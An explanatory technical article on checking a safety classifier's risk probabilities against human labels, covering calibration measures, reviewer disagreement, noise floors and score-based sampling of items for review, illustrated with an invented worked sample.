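# Checking a safety classifier's risk probabilities against human labels

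## What the audit compares

A safety classifier is a program that estimates how likely a piece of content is to break a safety policy. AI companies use such classifiers with their models. One may screen users' prompts, another the model's responses, and another the actions of an AI agent, a system that runs code or uses other tools on a user's behalf. Most classifiers give each item a risk probability, a number between 0 and 1. A prompt with a risk probability of 0.30 should have a 30% chance of violating the policy.

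To check whether the classifier's scores can be read as probabilities, an auditor compares them with human labels. Reviewers label a sample of the same items, giving a 1 if they judge that an item violates the policy and a 0 if they judge that it does not. A single label is weak evidence, since an item scored 0.30 may or may not be a violation. But if reviewers label a hundred items scored 0.30 and find sixty violations, the classifier understates the risk.

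### Where the number comes from

Guard models are language models that developers have trained to moderate conversations. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, separate two tasks: prompt classification, where the guard model receives only the user's input, and response classification, where it receives the input together with the reply. Either way it answers in text, typically with "safe" or "unsafe" and then, for unsafe content, the kind of harm. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a raw score called a logit, and the risk probability uses the logits of the two verdict tokens alone:

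s = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(v))

Here u is the logit of "unsafe" and v is the logit of "safe". With u = 2 and v = 1, s is 0.73. The calculation ignores every other token, so the probabilities of the two verdicts sum to 1 even if the model assigned most of its probability to another word.

General-purpose models can do the same job with a suitable prompt. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked a model to choose between A (flag the item) and B (leave it), and used the probability of A as the risk probability. The wording of such a prompt can change the probability considerably. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, wrote 15 versions of one instruction for models that judge images and text, all describing the same task. The unsafe probability of a given input varied across the versions with an average standard deviation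 of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. An audit therefore applies to a model with one exact prompt, and the auditor has to repeat it if the wording changes.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers the model computes while processing text, instead of its written answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe reduces the activations to one number x and passes it through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (The two-token formula above is the same function with x = u − v.) The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

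Anthropic also uses probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines its probe's output as the probability that an exchange between user and assistant is harmful, recomputed at every token. The labels, however, apply to whole exchanges, so an auditor must first decide which of perhaps several hundred probabilities to use as the exchange's score, such as the last or the highest.

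Monitors of agent actions can use a cruder method, in which a language model reads the record of what the agent did, reasons about it and writes down a number. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses suspicion scores from such a monitor to decide which cases go to human auditors. Hu also collected written confidence scores from 1 to 10, which he rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These were the only scores he had for gpt-5.4-mini, because its interface does not show token probabilities.

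Other services return a score without making clear how they produced it. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide covers a free service that scores text and images, including the arguments that a model passes to its tools. It describes each score as the model's "confidence" that the input contains a given kind of content. Liu and colleagues left such services out of their study because one cannot simply interpret the scores as probabilities. An auditor can still check these scores against human labels. If 30% of the items scored 0.30 are violating, the score works as a probability, however it was produced.

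### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

where S is the risk probability of a randomly drawn item and Y is its label. In words: among the items with score s, a share s are violating. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and reprint a tally from 1920. Of 15 forecasts that put the chance of rain at 40 to 49%, rain followed 8, or 53%, so those forecasts ran a little low.

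Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels after a chosen threshold is used to turn the scores into yes or no. Discrimination is how well the scores rank violating items above the others, and it depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen violating item has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violating one.

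Suppose that 10 prompts out of 100 are violating, and that a classifier gives those ten a score of 0.30 and the other ninety 0.20. The ranking is perfect, and so is the accuracy at a threshold of 0.25. But the calibration is very poor, because all of the prompts at 0.30 are violating and none of those at 0.20 are. A team that treated the scores as probabilities would expect 21 violations instead of 10. If the team blocked only prompts scoring above 0.50, it would catch none of the violations but still have an accuracy of 90%.

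A program can also be perfectly calibrated without showing which prompts to worry about, as it would be if it gave every one of these prompts a score of 0.10. Weng and colleagues make this point about constant predictions, whose calibration error is their distance from the observed rate.

Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change the AUROC, so good ranking is not evidence of calibration. Developers often publish only ranking measures. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve, another ranking measure, for each category of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It gives no calibration figure, so a developer who receives a score of 0.80 cannot tell from it how often items with that score are violating. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science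 of AI Agent Reliability*, report ranking and calibration separately when they compare agents' stated confidence with their success at tasks, which seems better.

### The worked sample

The following sample is invented. It has 1,000 items, and to keep the arithmetic simple the classifier gives only five different scores.

| Risk probability | Items | Violating items that the scores imply | Items that reviewers labelled violating | Observed rate |
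|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 600 | 12 | 18 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 36 | 28 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 134 | 110 | 11% |

The classifier's mean score is 13.4%, while 11% of all items are violating (the base rate). The classifier ranks items decently, with an AUROC of 0.82 when ties count as half. Accuracy is nearly uninformative here because the classifier's verdicts match 89.4% of the labels at a threshold of 0.50, while a program that never flagged anything would match 89.0%.

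A reliability diagram shows this pattern by plotting the risk probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line marking perfect calibration. The worked sample gives five points. The point for 0.02 is slightly above the diagonal, at 3%, and the point for 0.10 is on it. The other three are below the line, by 10 percentage points at 0.30 and by 20 at both 0.60 and 0.90. The classifier therefore overstates the risk of the items it scores highly and slightly understates the risk of those it scores lowest. A classifier whose scores are too extreme in this way is called overconfident.

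Silva Filho and colleagues suggest reading such a diagram horizontally, because an operator can change the scores but not the observed rates. Read this way, the point at 0.60 is too far to the right and belongs at 0.40. They also warn about a plotting error. Real classifiers seldom give two items exactly the same score, so the auditor has to group similar scores into bins. Each point should be plotted at the average score of its bin. If it is plotted at the middle of the bin, even a perfectly calibrated classifier can appear to miss the diagonal by up to half a bin's width.

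### Confidence in the verdict

Most papers on guard models use "calibration" for a slightly different property. They convert the risk probability s into a verdict, "violating" above 0.50 and "not violating" below it, and treat the probability of that verdict, max(s, 1 − s), as the classifier's confidence. Liu and colleagues do this, as does Hu. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the verdicts it gives with 0.90 confidence are right 90% of the time. Calibration diagrams for this property start at 0.50, the lowest possible confidence, and plot items with risk probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 together because both have a confidence of 0.90.

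Merging groups of predictions can hide large errors. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an example with two equally large groups of patients, in which every diagnosis has a confidence of 0.6. The diagnoses are right for 20% of one group and all of the other. Overall accuracy is therefore 60%, so the measured calibration error is zero.

Suppose a safety classifier gives 100 items a risk probability of 0.60, and 20 of them are violating. It gives another 100 items a risk probability of 0.40, and none are violating. Its verdicts are right for 20 items in the first group and all 100 in the second, so its accuracy is 60%, which matches its 60% confidence in each verdict. But the risk probabilities add up to 100 expected violating items, and there are only 20.

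If a classifier overstates the risk at both 0.60 and 0.40, it is too confident in "violating" and not confident enough in "not violating", and the two errors cancel. They also cancel if it understates the risk at both scores. If it overstated the risk at 0.60 and understated it at 0.40, both verdicts would be overconfident and the error would show. The test is therefore worst at detecting a classifier that errs in the same direction throughout, which is also the kind that most distorts an estimate of how much violating content there is.

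The example above shows that, even with two classes, the definition of calibration based on confidence is not equivalent to the others unless one also looks at each verdict separately, as Gupta and Ramdas recommend. Silva Filho and colleagues at one point call the definitions equivalent for two classes, but later in their survey they note that the two ways of measuring the error differ even then.

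In the worked sample, the confidence scale mostly dilutes the classifier's error. Only 70% of the 40 items with a risk of 0.90 are violating, a gap of 20 points. The confidence scale groups these items with the 200 at a risk of 0.10, where the verdict "not violating" is right 180 times. Together, 208 of the 240 verdicts are right, which is 87% against a stated 90%, so the gap shrinks to about 3 points. The confidence scale also makes the classifier look underconfident on the items at a risk of 0.30, even though it overstates their risk. Its verdict on them, "not violating" with a confidence of 0.70, is right 80% of the time.

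### What the probabilities are for

Operators use the scores first of all to decide what to block. Let F be the loss from blocking a harmless item and M the loss from letting a violating one through. Blocking an item with score s makes sense when the expected loss from letting it through, s × M, is larger than the expected loss from blocking it, (1 − s) × F, so the threshold is F / (F + M). The threshold is 0.50 when the two losses are equal and 0.10 when M is nine times F.

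The rule depends on calibration. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the operator in the worked sample would block all 60 items scored 0.60 and be wrong about 36 of them, whereas letting them all through would have led to only 24 mistakes. A threshold chosen on one dataset also may not transfer to another, as happened in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).

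Scores also determine which items get a closer look. Kramár and colleagues rely on their probe when its score is very low or very high and pass everything in between to a larger language model. Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and send about a tenth of it to one that uses more. Hu tests what happens when people take over the items for which a model's confidence is lowest.

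Some of these arrangements need only the order of the scores. The monitor in *Back to Basics* has an audit budget of 1%, so auditors review the most suspicious 1% of cases, whether their scores are 0.90 or 0.09. An operator who sends reviewers everything above 0.50 also needs the values themselves, if only to predict how many violations the reviewers will find. In the worked sample, that rule selects 100 items whose scores imply 72 violations, but the reviewers find 52.

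The sum of the scores estimates how many items violate the policy, including items that no person has seen. This matters to social networks, where hundreds of classifiers score every item but people label only a small part, as *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) uses scores from Perspective, a service for detecting toxic comments, to estimate how common such comments were each week of 2022 in news discussions on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. Both papers use a labelled sample to work out how the scores relate to the true labels, rather than assuming the raw scores are accurate.

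In the worked sample, the raw scores sum to 134 against 110 labelled violations, an overestimate of 22%. The overestimate would be larger if the classifier did not also understate the risk of the 600 items scored 0.02, which contain 18 violations where the scores imply 12. That gap of one percentage point looks small on a diagram, but ordinary traffic may consist mostly of such items. If the sample had another 9,000 of them with the same 3% violation rate, the scores would sum to 314 and the number of violations would rise to 380, so the classifier would underestimate the total even though its errors at each score were unchanged.

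## Deciding what a correct probability would be when reviewers disagree

Suppose five reviewers read a comment, three of them flag it, and a classifier gives it a risk probability of 0.60. Whether 0.60 is a good score depends on what it is the probability of, and at least four definitions are in use. The same classifier can pass an audit under one definition and fail under another, so the auditor should choose a definition before collecting labels.

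### Four possible targets

The score could be the probability that the comment violates the policy as correctly applied. The comment then has one right answer, the reference label, and the reviewers' votes are evidence about it. A score of 0.60 expresses the classifier's uncertainty, which a better classifier could reduce. This target suits policies with clear rules, such as a ban on instructions for making nerve agents. The blocking threshold F / (F + M) is also based on this target, because F and M are losses on items that really are harmless or violating. Nobody observes the reference label directly, so the auditor has to approximate it with labels from experts or carefully trained reviewers.

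Alternatively, the score could be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer would flag the comment. The correct score is then the share of reviewers in a given pool who would flag it, and further study of the comment would not move that score closer to 0 or 1. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) points out that this creates an ambiguity when a model gives every answer the same probability, because either people find all the answers plausible or the prediction is unreliable. The random-reviewer target suits content whose harm depends on how people take it, and it can be used to predict how many flags a review team will raise.

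In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a Polish guard model to predict the share of volunteers who put a text in each category of harm. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with 7 to 8 ratings per text on average. The evaluation, however, used yes-or-no labels. A text counted as harmful if at least 60% of its raters said so, but the model counted as flagging it if the predicted share was at least 0.50. If 4 of 7 volunteers called a text harmful and the model predicted exactly 4/7, or about 0.57, that prediction would count as a false alarm.

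Many benchmarks publish only the majority vote of a small panel. Checking a classifier against these labels tests whether its probabilities match the chance that a majority of such a panel would flag the item. That is the right target if a panel's vote decides what happens to the content, for instance on appeal. Otherwise, the main reason to use it is that the labels already exist.

A monitor may also have to score a response that the model is still writing. Even if reviewers always agreed, the outcome would be uncertain because the rest of the text does not exist yet. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) define the target as the probability that the finished response will be unsafe, given the prompt and the first few tokens. To estimate it, they had the language model continue from the same point 16 times and used the share of unsafe continuations. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe,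 the target is 0.25. This suits a system that has to decide whether to stop a response early. However, the target is specific to one language model with one set of sampling settings, and another model judged the continuations. That judge agreed with the dataset's own labels on 94.3% of 1,000 responses. An auditor who wants human labels would need people to read the continuations.

### How a vote changes the numbers

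If 60% of reviewers would flag an item, a panel of five that decides by majority vote has a 0.68 probability of flagging it. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three (0.346), four (0.259) or five (0.078) members flag it. A classifier score of 0.60 for such items matches the probability that a random reviewer would flag them, but is 8 percentage points below the probability that the panel would.

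The correct score also depends on panel size. For the same item, it is 0.65 with three reviewers and about 0.93 with 51. For items that fewer than half of reviewers would flag, the correct score falls instead as the panel grows. If 20% of reviewers would flag an item, a majority of five will flag it only 6% of the time. A classifier that predicts these shares perfectly will therefore look underconfident when checked against majority votes, especially with larger panels.

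The worked sample has one label per item. Reviewers flagged 24 of the 60 items scored 0.60. Perhaps every reviewer would flag those 24 and none would flag the other 36, in which case panels of five, deciding by majority, would flag the same 24. But perhaps each of the 60 items would be flagged by 40% of reviewers. The single labels would look the same, yet panels would flag only about 19 items, and the classifier's overstatement would grow from 20 percentage points to 28. The effect is reversed for the 40 items scored 0.90. If each of them would be flagged by 70% of reviewers, panels would flag 84% of them, and the overstatement would shrink from 20 points to 6.

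An auditor with only one label per item cannot distinguish these cases. One label is enough to check the classifier's probabilities against the judgment of a random reviewer, as long as reviewers get their items at random, but the auditor cannot use the result to work out how well the probabilities match the reviewers' vote.

### Whether there is one right answer

Many labelling projects use training to remove disagreement between annotators. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, annotators read detailed guidelines, labelled a trial batch and discussed the cases on which they differed. They could start the main task only after agreeing with the gold-standard labels at least 80% of the time. This makes sense if the guidelines settle most cases and the annotators only need to learn them.

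*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect disagreement to have a mixture of causes. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's prompt when the instructions ask only about the reply. The policy may be vague, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a lesson may quote it. Or annotators may have different values. Training fixes misunderstandings and clearer wording fixes vagueness, but a difference in values requires deciding whose view should count. A majority vote doesn't show which of these caused a disagreement. The causes also overlap, since making a vague policy precise often means choosing between values.

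An auditor can get a rough idea of which target to use by asking reviewers to discuss a sample of the items they disagreed on. If discussion resolves most of the disagreements, the reference label is a reasonable target, with some allowance for reviewer error. If reviewers understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the share q describes the item better than either verdict.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that a classifier's probabilities should not be checked against the majority vote when people disagree. They focus on the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups items with similar scores and averages the absolute gap between stated probability and observed rate. They use the confidence version, which considers only the model's preferred answer. An ideal classifier would report, for every item, the exact share of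 people who choose each answer. Its preferred answer would always match the majority, so its accuracy would be 100%. But its confidence would be below 100% on every item where people disagree, and ECE would count the whole gap between its accuracy and its average confidence as error.

Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The ideal classifier had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a single number T, cut the ordinary model's ECE to 0.03. They therefore propose comparing the predicted probabilities, item by item, with the shares of people who chose each label. With yes-or-no safety labels, one of their measures is |s − q|. By that measure, temperature scaling helped much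 less. It lowered the average distance from 0.26 to 0.22 and left fewer items with almost no error.

The argument is convincing if the auditor wants to know what people think. But some summaries of the paper go too far in calling calibration to the majority vote ill-defined. If 60% of reviewers would flag an item, a panel of five that decides by majority has a 68% chance of flagging it, so a score of 0.60 is too low for an operator who uses such panels to decide every case. The item-by-item measures also need many labels for every item, which few datasets have, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell real disagreement from careless labelling.

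### Keeping ECE but changing the label

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) still use ECE, but they replace the vote with one randomly drawn annotation for each item and average the ECE over 100 such draws. This compares the classifier's probabilities with what a randomly chosen annotator would say, so the ideal classifier no longer fails.

Their toy case shows what can go wrong with votes. Annotators label points in three clusters and agree completely on the two outer ones. In the middle cluster, 70% choose one class and 30% another, so the vote always goes to the first. The researchers trained a small neural network on the votes and then applied temperature scaling, also fitted to the votes. ECE against the votes fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against the annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and a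 temperature below 1 makes probabilities more extreme, so scaling pushed the network towards certainty in the middle cluster, although the correct probability there was 0.70. Two other standard methods did the same.

The study also used real annotations from two datasets, ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs with about 51 annotations each. The table gives ECE against the annotators for two models on each dataset.

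| Method | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 4.97% | 4.99% | 27.79% | 35.97% |
| Temperature fitted to votes | 4.29% | 4.48% | 10.55% | 11.63% |
| Temperature fitted to all annotations | 1.51% | 0.85% | 3.22% | 3.45% |
| Temperature fitted to one random annotation per item | 1.45% | 0.81% | 2.82% | 3.20% |

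Fitting to votes helped here, unlike in the toy case. These models started out so overconfident that fitting to either target made their probabilities less extreme, but fitting to votes didn't correct them enough. On the first CIFAR-10H model, the best temperature T was 2.03 for votes and 3.18 for annotations. The problem was the target rather than the method, since a far more flexible correction fitted to votes did slightly worse than temperature scaling on all four models.

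The last row is the most useful for an auditor with a limited budget. Using one random annotation per item worked as well as using all of them, because the method estimates only one number and the noise in individual labels averages out over thousands of items. A team that only wants to fit such a correction can therefore label many items once instead of a few items many times.

Calibrating to annotators makes ECE measured against the vote worse on disputed items. Tao and colleagues accept this, noting that the two measures coincide wherever people agree. ECE can also miss errors because it averages over items with similar scores. A classifier that gives 0.50 both to items with a share of 30% and to items with a share of 70% can have an ECE of zero, even though the distance |s − q| is 0.20 for every item.

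### The noise that a small panel leaves

Even a classifier that knew the exact share of reviewers who would flag each item could not match the labels of a small panel. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the risk probability and the label. If k reviewers label an item independently, each with probability q of flagging it, the share m who flag it has mean q and variance q(1 − q)/k. This variance is the expected squared error of a classifier that outputs q when the label is m.

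Now write the error s − m as (s − q) + (q − m) and square it. The result is (s − q)² + (q − m)² plus the cross term 2(s − q)(q − m). The cross term averages to zero because m is q on average, and the average of (q − m)² is the variance. So

expected squared error = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)/k

The first part is the classifier's own error. The second is a noise floor that remains even if s = q. For an item with a share of 60%, the floor is 0.24 with one reviewer, 0.048 with five and less than 0.005 with 51. A perfect score of 0.60 therefore has an expected error of 0.24 against a single label, while a poor score of 0.90 has an expected error of 0.09 + 0.048 = 0.138 against a panel of five. Auditors can compare Brier scores from audits with different numbers of reviewers per item only after subtracting the floor.

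Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) use such a floor in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, a study of cyberbullying in Instagram comments. Five crowd workers had rated each comment as not cyberbullying or as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. The researchers kept 9,553 comments that most of the workers considered cyberbullying and for which one severity level had the most votes. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of these.

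With three levels, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them, and the floor for one comment becomes (1 − Σq²)/5, where q is the share of workers who chose each level. If three workers call a comment moderate and two call it severe, its floor is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/5 = 0.096, twice the 0.048 above because both levels count. A unanimous comment has a floor of 0. The average floor over the corpus was 0.069.

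Starting from a model trained on majority votes, the study measured how far each step brought its predictions towards the workers' shares:

| Step | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model trained on votes | 0.294 |
| Temperature scaling fitted to votes | 0.182 |
| 12-parameter correction fitted to votes | 0.164 |
| The same correction fitted to the shares | 0.144 |
| Model retrained on the shares, then corrected | 0.137 |
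| Noise floor | 0.069 |

About half of the 0.144 is noise from having only five workers, so the distance still to go is smaller than that. The true floor is probably higher than 0.069, because the estimate uses the observed shares in place of the real ones, and small groups tend to agree more than the population they come from. With five labels, this lowers the estimate by a fifth on average, and correcting for it gives about 0.086. Bisharat and colleagues say that a model that reads only the text may not be able to get even that low.

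Most of these differences did not show up in accuracy. The five strongest of 11 systems all scored between 0.68 and 0.70 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each severity level equal weight. The correction reached 0.146 whether the researchers fitted it to one label per comment or to all five, which is consistent with what Tao and colleagues found about single labels. The gain from using shares did not extend to two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse of chatbots, where a correction fitted to the shares was no better than temperature scaling fitted to votes.

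It is also unclear how much of the disagreement was about values. The workers had a rubric with examples, and the study attributes the remaining differences to the subjectivity of the task, but some may have come from carelessness. The workers earned about four cents per comment, and although they faced attention checks, the researchers deliberately did not filter the labels by each worker's reliability. If some labels were mistakes, a model that reproduces the shares also reproduces them.

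The same formula applies to the figures in *ProbGuard*, with 16 continuations in place of k reviewers. For one language model and dataset, ProbGuard's Brier score was 0.0141. In a separate check on the same model and dataset, targets based on 16 continuations differed from targets based on 128 by 0.071 (root mean square), a mean squared difference of 0.005. Roughly a third of ProbGuard's error was probably sampling noise. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, had a Brier score of 0.40 on the same test. Part of that gap reflects the choice of target, because Llama Guard classifies the text it is given and was not trained to predict how ten tokens will continue.

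### Disputed items and costly mistakes

The choice of target also matters when an operator uses the scores to decide which items people should check. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 online comments against the share of raters who called each one toxic. The classifier was badly overconfident by this standard. When it gave comments from ordinary traffic a score of 0.97, an average of only 49% of raters called them toxic. Yadav warns against reading the share as a risk of error, because a share of 50% means that people are divided about the comment, not that removing it has a 50% chance of being an objective mistake.

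The two readings favour different items for review. Yadav first looked for the quarter of comments that divided raters most. Choosing the comments with scores closest to 0.50 did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. A second signal measured how undecided the classifier was on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat or an insult, and reached 0.75. (This advantage did not carry over to a hate-speech dataset, where the AUROC was 0.52.)

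When the aim was to save money, the order reversed. Sending people the comments with scores near 0.50 worked best, and the six questions were about as good as choosing at random. Yadav made a missed toxic comment (cost M) five times as costly as a wrong removal (cost F), which puts the threshold at 1/6, or about 0.17. The success of sending comments near 0.50 was partly luck, because the classifier overstated toxicity and a score of 0.50 corresponded to a share of only 24%, which is near the threshold. For calibrated scores s, Yadav recommends ranking items by the smaller of s × M and (1 − s) × F, the expected loss from the better automatic decision.

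Bisharat and colleagues reached a similar result on cyberbullying. They sent 30% of comments to people and measured the model's accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was 77.0% when they chose which comments to send by the model's confidence alone, and 77.2% when they also used the workers' actual disagreement, a difference well within chance.

*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) estimates how a crowd would label an item and withholds the model's answer if the model's probabilities are too far from that estimate. The researchers measured accuracy averaged over every possible share of items withheld. On 312 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the best version scored 0.858, against 0.811 for withholding the least confident answers. On hate speech, the method did no better than confidence (0.929 against 0.930), although it did do better on three hate-speech datasets not used in training.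 The difference between the two tasks may come from the labels. The system could learn from 100 judgments per sentence pair, but the researchers found no hate-speech dataset with more than five per item, so they had to simulate a crowd from models of individual annotators.

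## Choosing which items people review

The simplest way to choose items is to draw them at random from live traffic, with every item equally likely to be chosen. The sample then resembles the traffic, so the auditor can use its averages without adjustment. But most live traffic is harmless, so the sample will contain few violations. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged only 27 unsafe. Violations of some policies are far rarer. If 1 item in 10,000 violates a policy, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no violations of that policy.

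Low probabilities are also hard to check. Suppose that a classifier gives a group of items a risk probability of 0.1% when the true rate is 0.2%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing, using a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the classifier is right. With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.002, the number of reviews needed is about

n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

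which comes to roughly 10,000. That many reviews should turn up 10 violations if the classifier is right and 20 if it is wrong, and chance alone often moves such counts by three or four. With 1,000 reviews, the auditor would be trying to tell one violation from two. All 10,000 reviews have to come from that one score group, so a random sample of all traffic would have to be larger still.

### Sampling by score

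The classifier has already scored every item, so the auditor can use the scores to choose which items people review. The auditor first divides the items into groups with similar scores, called strata, then sets a number of reviews for each stratum and draws that many items from it at random. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which uses this design to compare chatbots, sets these numbers before anyone sees a label. Otherwise, an auditor could keep sampling a stratum until the result looked right.

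An item's selection probability is the number of items reviewed in its stratum divided by the total number of items in that stratum. In the analysis, each reviewed item gets a weight of 1 divided by its selection probability. This weight is the number of items in the traffic that the reviewed item represents.

Suppose 100,000 items have the same mix of scores and the same violation rates as the worked sample, and the auditor reviews 200 items at each score.

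| Risk probability | Items in traffic | Reviews | Weight | Violations found | Violations after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60,000 | 200 | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| 0.10 | 20,000 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.30 | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 0.60 | 6,000 | 200 | 30 | 80 | 2,400 |
| 0.90 | 4,000 | 200 | 20 | 140 | 2,800 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 286 | 11,000 |

The same 1,000 reviews now find 286 violations instead of about 110, and the weights still bring the estimated base rate back to 11%.

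An equal split makes the observed rate more precise at high scores but less precise at low ones. At a score of 0.90, it cuts the standard error from 7.2 percentage points to 3.2, because the auditor reviews 200 items there instead of 40. At 0.02, it raises the standard error from 0.7 points to 1.2, which is larger than the one-point error the auditor would need to find.

The Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the base rate. It makes the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to the stratum's size times √(r(1 − r)), where r is its violation rate. Here that gives 409, 240, 160, 118 and 73 reviews, from the lowest-scoring stratum to the highest. But nobody knows r before the review, so Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, make each stratum's quota proportional to its size. Within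 a stratum, they favour items that the classifier seems likely to have got wrong, and use weights to correct for this. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were about nine times as efficient as 100 random ones. The gains on other datasets were mostly much smaller, and on some of them a method without strata did better.

An auditor could also put the classifier's scores into the Neyman formula in place of r, but those scores are what the audit is testing. If a stratum has a stated risk of 0.1% and a true rate of 1%, the formula gives it only about a third of the weight it should have. The audit is therefore most likely to review too few items from strata where the classifier misses harm.

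A minimum number of reviews for the low-score strata protects against this. In the worked sample, the items scored 0.02 contain 18 of the 110 violations, and their share of violations would be larger in traffic with more low-scoring items. To set the minimum, the auditor can use the rule that if n reviews find no violations, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 items and find no violations.

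The minimum should be higher if reviewers miss things. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested language models that search the records of AI agents' test runs for flaws in the tests. They calculated that about 75 clean records would rule out a flaw rate of 5%, rather than the 60 given by the rule above, because they assumed that human graders catch only 80% of flaws.

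### What the weights correct

Within a stratum, the draw ignores whether an item is violating. The reviewed items with a score of 0.60 are therefore a random sample of all items with that score, and their observed rate is unbiased however many of them the auditor chose to review:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, reviewed) = P(Y = 1 | S = s)

A reliability diagram for the five scores above needs no weights. (If a stratum covers a range of scores and the draw favours some of them, the auditor has to weight the items within it too.)

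Measures that average over all items do need weights, because the sample has too many high scores. Cross-entropy in the table below is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the label that occurred.

| Measure | Unweighted | Weighted to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 28.6% | 11.0% |
| Brier score | 0.164 | 0.079 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.501 | 0.276 |
| ECE | 0.102 | 0.036 |
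| Share of violations scored above 0.50 | 77% | 47% |

Without weights, the classifier's probabilities look about twice as bad as they are by the Brier score and nearly three times as bad by ECE, but the classifier seems much better at catching violations than it is. This last error occurs because, as *Calibrate-Extrapolate* warns, sampling by score changes the distribution of violating items' scores in the sample, so the auditor should not read that distribution directly from the reviewed items.

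The correction can be large. Mohl and colleagues deliberately oversampled records that their scanners had flagged. One scanner, designed to detect tests with ambiguous answer formats, had flagged 14 (70%) of the 20 reviewed records in which people found this flaw. After weighting, its estimated detection rate was 25% (95% interval 13% to 51%), because each flawed record it had missed represented many unreviewed records. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, prints weighted and unweighted rates side by side so that readers can see how much the weights change the results. Safety audits could easily do the same.

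Auditors can reuse a labelled sample to check a second classifier if they kept each item's selection probability. They then also need to weight the observed rates, because the sample was drawn using the first classifier's scores, not the second's.

### Reviewing only what someone flagged

Many teams already have a large stock of human labels because moderators review whatever the classifier flags. In the worked sample, a team that reviewed only items scored above 0.50 could check the scores of 0.60 and 0.90. It would learn nothing about the other 900 items, which contain 58 of the 110 violations, so its records would include none of the violations that the classifier missed.

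Such records can miss many unsafe posts. In the Bluesky study's random sample, Bluesky's moderation service had labelled 6 of the 27 unsafe posts, all automatically. Human moderators had labelled none, which is consistent with them usually seeing only posts that someone has reported or a system has picked out.

Labelling the highest-scored items has the same weakness. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) tested this method on image classifiers for rare categories and found that it missed false negatives, which made the classifiers look better than they were.

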